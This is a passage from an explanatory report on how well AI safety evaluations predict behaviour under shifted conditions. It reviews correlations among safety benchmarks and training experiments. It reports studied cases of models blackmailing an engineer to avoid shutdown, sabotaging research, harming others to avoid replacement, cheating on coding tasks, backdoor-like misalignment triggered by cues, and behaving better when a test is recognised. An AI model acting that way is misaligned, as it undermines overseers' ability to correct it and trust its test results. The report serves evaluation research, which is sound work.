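The curve β is the strongest evidence that one test can predict another. Among the standard models that Taori and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy accounted for almost all the variation in accuracy on Recht's test set, about 95% of it on two other natural shifts, and 83% on a fourth. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern for variants of ImageNet and another image collection, and for satellite and wildlife pictures from WILDS, across models that differed in design, training time and amount of data. If accuracy under each of two shifts closely follows ordinary accuracy, a model's rank under one shift predicts its rank under the other.

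The storefront results fit this pattern and show its main limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested five networks, whose errors under ordinary conditions ran from 26.6% to 30.5%. Their order in France was the same except that the two worst traded places. But no one could have told from the ordinary scores that every network's error would roughly double in France and barely change with the older camera. Each shift has its own line, which can only be found by testing models under that shift. The pattern is therefore useful for comparing models under shifts that people have already studied, but much less useful for predicting how much a model's accuracy will drop under a new one.

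Some shifts have no such line. Miller's team found weak correlations for some synthetic changes and for the tissue images from different hospitals. Damien Teney and colleagues found cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under the shift (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how researchers selected the models to compare.

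Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that to test whether a model relies on a misleading feature, a benchmark needs a shift under which relying on it does real damage. Models that gained ordinary accuracy from the feature should then lose accuracy under the shift, so the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation across models. In most popular benchmarks they do, and Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging methods meant to remove misleading features. This could be part of the reason plain training did so well in DomainBed. CoinRun levels with the coin against the wall are also a poor test of the proxy, because relying on the proxy does no damage there.

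### Stronger shifts and combined shifts

A shift with a precise name can still come in different strengths. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks with more than 20 methods, using only clean pictures and pictures at the lowest noise level, and then looked for the best networks at each level. These are the results of the best plainly trained networks at level 4:

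| Network | Noise level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50, about 70 times larger | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |

Someone who tested the larger network only at level 4 could reasonably have concluded that it was robust to noise. Some specialized methods held up better. But the networks that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise, so the best network at one level might not be the best at the next.

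Classifiers built on CLIP, an OpenAI image model pretrained on a vast collection of pictures, did as well on clean digits as networks trained from scratch. With the smallest amount of noise, one CLIP classifier fell more than 40 points behind those networks. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise was very rare in CLIP's training data.

Doing well under a strong shift doesn't guarantee doing well under a mild one either. Networks trained on heavy noise also handled light noise, but networks trained on upright and steeply rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones than networks trained only on upright digits. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that an agent behaving well at the companies with the messiest file systems will presumably behave well at tidier ones. The inference is safer if the hard cases contain the difficulties of the easier ones, and if the developer hasn't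 trained the agent specifically on the hard cases.

Conditions also tend to change together. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three kinds of shift that Wiles and colleagues had studied separately. They evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, using over 100,000 models. Combinations were usually harder than single shifts. The main exception was the misleading correlation, which was the hardest single shift, and adding others made it hardly any harder. A developer who has tested each shift separately therefore can't assume the agent will cope with several at once, although the worst single result may already be close to the combined one.

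Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. This fits with the finding that the best method keeps changing, since a method can help under every kind of shift without being the best under any. But they averaged each method's results over several datasets, and most of the shifts were controlled changes in properties such as color and size, so the result gives only modest support for expecting a particular model that passes under one shift to pass under another.

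Their experiments included general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures, and for some of these the wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. On the simple drawn figures, LLaVA-1.5 went from 49.0% to 86.4% when the team reworded the instruction and kept the pictures the same.

### When a measured difference bounds an unmeasured one

A developer who can't run tests at a new site may still be able to measure how it differs from the old one. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied what can be learned from such a comparison. They used data from two large projects in which laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments, for a total of 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they tried to predict the result at the new site from the full data at the old one, knowing only characteristics of the new participants such as age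 and education.

Adjusting for these characteristics was not enough. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the new results often missed them, because people with the same measured characteristics still responded differently at different sites. But the size of the measured difference was a useful guide to the size of the unexplained one. The team defined it as

measured shift = √(average of (difference in means ÷ standard deviation)²)

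with the average taken over the measured characteristics. It scaled the unexplained difference in results by a standard deviation too. On these scales, the unexplained difference was usually no larger than the measured shift. Intervals based on this bound reached the intended 95% for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

The team explains this with a model in which sites differ because of many small accidents, which disturb measured and unmeasured characteristics to about the same degree. The bound can fail if something makes the sites differ in a particular direction. The team gives the example of comparing a study of university students with one that recruited only middle-aged people.

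For the coding agent, the measured characteristics could be the size of the code base and the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent failed in 1% of episodes at the tested company, and a new company differs from it by 0.3 on this scale. The outcome of a single episode then has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the unexplained difference should be at most about 3 points. If the measured characteristics barely affect failures, the failure rate at the new company should be no higher than about 4%. This bound is useful, but it still allows the failure rate to quadruple. After a test with no failures, the standard deviation is zero and the bound is meaningless. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker, or a hazard such as junctions that is entirely absent from the tested company.

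### From accuracy to safety

Reusing a test shift has the same effect whether the test measures accuracy or safety, because the effect depends only on how the developer used the results. Safety could also plausibly drop suddenly when a shift becomes slightly stronger. For example, an agent may reliably ask permission on short tasks but stop asking on somewhat longer ones, and only a test at several lengths would show at what length it stops.

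The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy is much less likely to carry over to safe behavior. It appears among models that differ widely in skill, and the more skilled ones make fewer errors almost everywhere. The CoinRun agent was skilled, but more skill might only have made it better at running past the coin. Safety evaluations often produce few or no failures, which leaves little variation to fit a line to. Predicting safety also takes more precision, since an error of one percentage point hardly matters for an accuracy of 75% but is ten times a failure rate of 0.1%.

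A developer can give a language model a rule in words, such as "ask before deleting files", while these classifiers mostly had to infer their task from labeled pictures. This could make a language model's behavior more consistent across shifts than the image results suggest. But a language model, unlike the classifiers, may recognize that it is being tested. A shift that makes a situation look more artificial could therefore improve its behavior during the test, and the behavior would then get worse in deployment.

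## How well one safety evaluation predicts another

Expecting a model that passes under one shift to pass under others assumes that its safe behavior has a common source. One way to check this for language models is to compare their scores on different safety evaluations. If there is a common source, models that do well on one evaluation should tend to do well on the rest. The check is indirect because two evaluations usually differ in the behavior they measure as well as in their conditions. Two tests of whether an agent deletes files, run on different code bases, would probably agree more than a test of deletion and a test of flattery.

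### Thirty-three evaluations of OpenAI's models

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues looked for agreement between evaluations in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), a paper mainly about training models to have beneficial traits. They scored 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations. The topics included deception, compliance with harmful requests, factual accuracy, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

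A *Spearman correlation* compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation over all pairs of evaluations was 0.107. Randomly shuffling each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of the shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation for the 0.107.

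The team also calculated the *first principal component*, the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 28.2% of the variation. Much of this could arise by chance, because 13 models can differ in at most 12 independent ways, and the first component usually accounted for 15.3 to 20.8% even in shuffled data. The team then left out each evaluation in turn and predicted its ranking from the first component of the other 32. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.288.

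Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the evaluations partly reflect tendencies of the model as a whole. The data support this for these 13 models, but the shared part is small. With a correlation of 0.107, a model's rank on one evaluation accounts for about 1% of the variation in its rank on another.

Agreement between individual pairs of evaluations also varied widely around the average. Two evaluations of sycophancy agreed strongly, as did two that test whether a model notices missing information, but two evaluations of reward hacking did not. A good result on one test can therefore help predict the result on a closely related test, but tests named for the same behavior may not agree.

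### How many evaluations it takes to measure a common factor

A formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 shows what a correlation this low implies. Suppose each evaluation's score is the sum of a common factor and a part specific to that evaluation. If the scores have a variance of 1 and any two evaluations have a correlation of ρ, the common factor contributes ρ of the variance and the specific part contributes 1 − ρ. Averaging k evaluations leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific part by k. The share of the average's variance that comes from the common factor, called its *reliability*, is then

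reliability = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning.

| Evaluations averaged | Reliability if ρ = 0.107 (alignment) | Reliability if ρ = 0.675 (capability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
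| 33 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

On these assumptions, it takes about 33 alignment evaluations to measure their common factor as well as two capability benchmarks measure theirs.

Even a reliable measure of the common factor predicts any particular evaluation poorly. In the same model, the average of k evaluations has a correlation of √(ρ × reliability) with a new one. For 32 evaluations this is 0.29, close to the 0.288 that Jagadeesh and colleagues observed. More evaluations can't raise the correlation above √0.107, or 0.33, so the average can explain at most about 11% of the variation in a new evaluation. A developer who worries about one specific behavior would therefore learn more from a good test of that behavior than from dozens of tests of other behaviors.

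The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes one common factor, equal correlations between all pairs of evaluations, and a fair sample of the evaluations that matter. The real correlations were uneven, and the common factor could partly be general ability or a readiness to refuse, rather than safety.

The value of ρ is also uncertain. A reliability of 0.8 would require 16 evaluations if ρ were 0.2 and 76 if it were 0.05. The interval from the shuffled data shows what chance would produce if the evaluations were unrelated, but not how much the average would change with a different set of models. All 13 models came from one developer. This could have raised the correlations if newer models improved on many evaluations at once, or lowered them if similar training left the models too alike for their real differences to show.

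*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable a single correlation can be in a small group of models. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records of agent behavior seemed worse at declining harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. An average over hundreds of pairs is steadier than a single correlation, but all the pairs in OpenAI's study share the same 13 models.

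### When an extra test is worth running

The more strongly test results correlate, the better one test predicts the others and the less information each further test adds. A developer therefore can't argue both that one evaluation is enough because they all agree and that passing 33 of them provides 33 times as much evidence.

As with the image classifiers, these correlations measure how similarly two evaluations rank the models rather than how often each model fails. If every model scores between 99% and 100% on both evaluations, the rankings may be unrelated even though models that pass one reliably pass the other. A low correlation therefore means that one evaluation is a poor guide to how models rank on the other, but it may still predict whether a particular model will meet a fixed threshold.

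### Scaffolds and question formats

OpenAI's study can't separate the effect of what an evaluation measures from the effect of how it measures it. Gringras (2026) deliberately varied some of the measurement conditions in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A *scaffold* is the software around a language model that passes it inputs, carries out its actions or divides its work. The October 2026 version of the study analyzes 60,112 scored runs of six models from different developers. The models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks, on social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

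The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Much of the benchmark figure reflects different pass rates. Without a scaffold, models gave the desired answer 83.5% of the time on misconceptions but only 33.8% on sycophancy. A difference in difficulty doesn't by itself change which model looks safer. Two smaller effects matter more for prediction: differences between the models' overall levels explained 1.5% of the variation, and models doing better or worse on a particular benchmark than their overall level would suggest explained another 1.9%. A model's standing therefore depended at least as much on the benchmark as on any general tendency.

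The average effect of scaffolds is small, but it includes large effects that cancel out. The *map-reduce* scaffold splits a task into parts, has the model work on each separately, and combines the results. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Across all benchmarks and models, map-reduce lowered scores by 7.3 points, while the other two scaffolds lowered them by 0.8 points each.

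Part of the reason was that the map-reduce scaffold also changed the question format. When it split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options almost never reached the calls that worked on the parts, so the model was in effect answering an open-ended question. Gringras then compared the two formats directly by giving five models the same questions with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
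|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (a capability test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. On social bias, the failure rate was about seven times as high with answer options as without. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranked first with answer options and Opus 4.6 ranked first without them. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some or all of these gaps may come from the scoring rather than from a change in the models' behavior.

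### The generalizability coefficient

Many people would like to combine such results into one safety score per model. Gringras estimated how reliable that score would be with a *generalizability coefficient*, G. It is the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist if the evaluator drew new scaffolds and benchmarks of the same general kind:

G = M / (M + S/nₛ + B/n_b + R/(nₛn_b))

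M is the variance of the models' true averages. S and B are the variances from models responding differently to different scaffolds and benchmarks, R is the remaining variance, and nₛ and n_b are the numbers of scaffolds and benchmarks. A G of 1 means the average would rank models the same way under any new draw, and a G of 0 means it carries no lasting information about the models. If only the benchmarks varied, this would be the Spearman–Brown formula.

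For four benchmarks and four ways of running the models, G was 0.251. The published figures imply that B is roughly ten times M, so disagreement between benchmarks is the main problem. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to OpenAI's correlation gives similar values of 0.32 for four evaluations and 0.59 for 12.

The agreement is weak support, however, because the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. It includes zero as well as values that most people would call very good, so we can't tell from these data whether a combined score is useful. The data therefore can't justify releasing a model based on its combined score.

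The estimate has also changed a lot. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a G of 0.000 and concluded that no combined index of these benchmarks had any reliability. Gringras later excluded faulty records, chiefly 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the wrong Gemini model, and the estimate rose to 0.251. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58.

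### Safety scores that track capability

When safety evaluations agree, it may be because more capable models do better on all of them. Ren and colleagues scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of their results on 12 benchmarks, then correlated these scores with the models' safety scores. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, the misconceptions benchmark that Gringras also used. But it was −0.67 for sycophancy, meaning more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which scores harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games.

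Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of behavioral tendencies often don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. Their results for the bias benchmark BBQ illustrate the need to measure, since scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability on questions that contain enough information to answer, but −0.37 on questions that don't.

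A capable model will probably do well on ETHICS whether it acts on moral considerations or merely recognizes them, so a high score hardly favors one explanation over the other. Capability also accounts for some of the agreement in OpenAI's study. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the models' ability in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063. This was still more than chance would produce, but with a correlation that low, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 60 evaluations.

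In later work, the relationship between capability and safety scores depended on the test and the models. Wang and colleagues measured knowledge with two standard exams. Among about 20 models, more knowledgeable ones did better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such acts). When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and it is unclear from the data whether the change was real. Evaluators therefore can't use one general formula to correct safety scores for capability.

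### Three factors, or three ways of scoring

The 33 behaviors could reflect a handful of separate tendencies, rather than a single common factor or no shared factors at all. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using methods from educational testing. They treated eight safety benchmarks as exams and estimated each model's ability on each exam, accounting for how difficult the questions were and how well they distinguished between models. They then used the 134 models with complete results to find how many factors were needed to explain the correlations between the exams.

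One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. For comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three factors, although they say that they can't cleanly decide between two and three:

- refusal strictness, which raises scores on three tests of refusing harmful requests and lowers them on a test of answering harmless ones
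- truthfulness, which links TruthfulQA with a test of refusing harmful requests
- contextual harm, which links another test of refusal with one about health questions

Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a good result on one is practically useless for predicting the other. Tests of the same factor can be redundant. Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. About ten well-chosen questions reproduced either benchmark's ranking of models almost exactly, so most of the benchmarks' hundreds of questions add little to a comparison of models.

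The factors could partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored rather than what the factors are named for, because the three groups match the scoring methods exactly. All four benchmarks in the first group use a language model to score the answers, the two in the second use other kinds of automatic scorer, and both in the third use a program that searches for set phrases.

A larger study makes this suspicion more plausible. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, or even negatively. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Model rankings for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias from different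 benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations don't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several separate parts.

A developer who picks a second evaluation to confirm the first should check whether the two share a format and a scorer. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Questionnaires and agents

The largest gap may be between what a model says it would do and what it does. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) examine tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do or which action is right. They count ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI among these tests. Inferring from the answers that an agent is safe requires assuming that they predict the same model's behavior inside a scaffold, and that this behavior carries over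 from one real situation to another.

They doubt the first assumption because almost everything about the task changes. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in the same position would see a stream of office chat, emails and files, in which a single email mentions the replacement in passing. It would have to notice the email, work out what it implied and think of copying itself without anyone presenting this as a choice. It would then act through tools over many steps instead of picking one of two answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say the question is still empirically open.

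Gringras found that two of the three scaffolds hardly changed the average scores, but the models inside them were still answering benchmark questions, and their answers had no consequences in any environment. The finding shows that putting a questionnaire in a scaffold often makes little difference on average. Behavior on real tasks could still differ greatly from answers to questionnaires.

High agreement between questionnaires isn't reassuring either. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance. That component partly reflected how readily a model agrees with statements about having feelings and bodily experiences, whatever trait the questionnaire was meant to measure.

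Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that text-based tests can still be useful when they measure the harmful behavior directly. Skill at judging records of other agents' behavior had almost no correlation with declining harmful tasks as an agent, although the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models the team left out. But after adjusting for knowledge, declining harmful tasks had a correlation of 0.72 with refusing harmful chat requests when the prompts included tricks meant to get past safety training. In the chat test, a model that writes out dangerous instructions has already done the harmful thing. For the coding agent, the harmful act is deleting a file, so asking whether it would do so is closer to the judging test. An evaluator would learn more by giving the agent files and the means to delete them.

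## What safety training experiments found across several shifts

Comparing finished models shows how well one evaluation predicts another, but not what safety training changed in the models. To measure that, researchers can train copies of one model on different data and run every copy on the same tests, some similar to the training data and others less so. If the copies differ only on the most similar tests, the training probably taught something narrow. Several teams did this with language models in 2026. In some experiments the benefit disappeared on tests that differed only slightly from the training data, and in others it appeared on dozens of evaluations that had little in common with the training on the surface.

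### Training close to the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's behavior mainly to a shift from chat to tool use. Nearly all of its safety training was chat conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own through tools.

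The team thinks that in situations that safety training didn't cover, a model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An evaluator who tested only the scenario that used the name Claude would have underestimated how often the model sabotages research.

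Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three *honeypots*, which are scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. The three tested for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation. To improve this dataset, they temporarily told the model that wrote the responses to take ethics seriously, so that more of its responses explained why it was resisting. In a very different dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

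| Added training data | Amount | Misbehavior in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists and explains why | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on the honeypots, but their results differed in the team's automated audits, which look for a much wider range of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment in the audits, while the model trained on advice did better. A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that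 training.

When training is this close to the test, a pass is weak evidence that the model learned the general rule. The same was true of the coding agent whose developer kept adjusting it until it passed at one company. Kutasov and colleagues also object on practical grounds that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The advice data worked only partly because they differed from the test. As a last step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Small changes to the form of the training data could also help. When the team added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training, honeypot results improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

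The team used the honeypots to compare many versions of its datasets, so the honeypots were not a fully held-out shift. This is a reason to trust the audits more, even for the model trained on advice.

Improvements from training against benchmarks can carry over to other tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve scores on several benchmarks for it. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One likely reason is that each method had to do well on several benchmarks, so a trick specific to one would gain little. But a method that reduces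 deception on a new deception benchmark has generalized less than one that reduces many kinds of misbehavior.

### Effects that fade with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the effects of one kind of training at several distances from its training data. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its later training on tasks. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs that face a choice and do the right thing. Another trained on as many documents about AIs that do the wrong thing, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training, so any difference between them would come from the documents.

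| Tests, from nearest to furthest | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from which the documents were made | Clear differences in the expected order |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Seven chat evaluations | Good and bad documents about equal on five |
| Agentic evaluations of secret rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

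Training on stories about well-behaved AIs made a model look safer on some tests and less safe on others. It helped on the multiple-choice questions and on a blackmail test, which was one of the seven chat evaluations. But on another chat evaluation, about difficult tradeoffs that affect people's well-being, the version trained on stories about badly behaved AIs did better. Single agentic tests were no more reliable. The version trained on stories about well-behaved AIs was the best of the three at not falsifying logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking a long document.

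In the chat results, training on either kind of document did at least as well as training on neither, across all seven evaluations. If the researchers had tested only the documents about well-behaved AIs, they might have credited the good examples for the result. OpenAI suggests instead that reading about alignment made the topic more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved.

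Training on other kinds of documents has generalized further. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's written description of how its model should behave, can affect what the model learns from later examples. The researchers wrote two specs that endorsed the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec justified them by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about one of the specs, and then trained both on the same examples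 of cheese preferences. In areas the examples didn't cover, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The cheese examples fit two rules, as in the maze training, where color and shape always went together, so a test with new cheeses could not have told the two copies apart. But in the cheese experiment, the researchers could influence which rule each copy learned by stating the reason in advance.

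They then applied the method to a safety problem, using a spec about how an AI should think about its own replacement and about protecting its goals. After training on the documents, the models trained on simple one-question conversations that followed the spec. In the much more complicated test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. The misbehavior rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, both open models. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

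This is good evidence that a benefit can survive the shift from chat to tool use. But the test was far from the training only in format and was close to it in subject, since the spec covered the motives that the test provokes. So the result is weaker evidence about unrelated failures, such as flattery or careless deletion of files.

At least two differences between the experiments could explain why Li and colleagues succeeded and OpenAI did not. Li and colleagues used documents that explain principles, while OpenAI used stories about particular choices. Li and colleagues also followed the documents with examples of good behavior, and neither stage worked nearly as well alone. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which its documents may have needed to have an effect. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered.

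A test can also become too easy to show differences between methods. Training on up to 80,000 example conversations with reasoning brought Qwen3-32B close to zero misbehavior, whether or not it had also been trained on the documents. Li and colleagues say that harder evaluations are needed to tell whether the documents still help at that point.

### Failures that return near the training data

When the training data contain harmful examples, the relation to distance can be reversed, so that a model may pass ordinary tests but fail on prompts that resemble its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models trained on narrow harmful data, such as programs with hidden security flaws. Such training can make a model harmful in general, as it did in the experiments with bad medical advice. The usual test for this *emergent misalignment*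 counts harmful answers to eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

The researchers tried several remedies that developers might use, and then ran the questions both in their usual form and with a cue from the training data. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1:

| Training | Harmful answers, usual questions | Harmful answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
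| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when told to answer in a code template |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% with the same template |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

All four models would have passed a test that used only the usual questions. The cues didn't have to look suspicious, since the 8.7% figure came from a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

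The remedies helped somewhat. In the third row, the good chat answers removed nearly all of the harmful behavior even with the cue, although it was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. The effect also varied between models, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior or makes it seem acceptable. This is meant to make the model connect the behavior with the instruction rather than adopt it in general. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from facts about Adolf Hitler's life to identify as Hitler when a question asked for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the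 behavior almost vanished without the instruction but appeared nearly 100% of the time with it.

Similar instructions also brought the behavior back, as did the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. The rates depended heavily on the training run. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some models never identified as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. As with the maze agents, a good test result for a model from one run would have been a poor predictor of how a model from another run would behave.

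These were small experiments, and the researchers added the harmful data on purpose, so the rates don't show how common the problem is in released models. The training was also artificial in a way that may exaggerate the effect. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, the exact training instruction later produced harmful answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% when another model had written the answers. The researchers didn't see this reduction in every model they tried.

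Models can learn to separate the two kinds of situation even when their training contains no good examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* trained three families of open models only on harmful examples, each with a trigger phrase. The models gave harmful answers at most 1% of the time without the trigger and 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with it. Rephrased triggers also worked, so the models were responding to the meaning and not just the exact words.

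Dubiński and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's research, which MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks had become misaligned more broadly. After further safety training based on chat, it behaved well in chat tests, and an evaluator who ran only those tests would have thought the problem was solved. The model was still misaligned in agentic tests.

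Tests for this kind of failure have to start from the training data. Suppose a few of the coding agent's training examples showed it deleting files without permission, all in projects written in one unusual programming language. A test at a company that doesn't use the language would put the agent in a new environment but would be unlikely to trigger the behavior. The developer would do better to look for such examples in the training data and build similar test cases.

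### Training that helped on most evaluations

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who compared 33 evaluations to prepare for a training experiment, have had the broadest success so far. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. The conversations covered 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. A comparison model started from the same point and had the same amount of training, but only on the standard data.

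On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. On 53 other evaluations, with different formats, subjects and graders, the trained model gained an average of 9.1 percentage points and did better on 44. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. An evaluation picked at random from the 53 would have had an 83% chance of showing an improvement, a 57% chance of showing a significant one, and a 6% chance of showing a significant decline.

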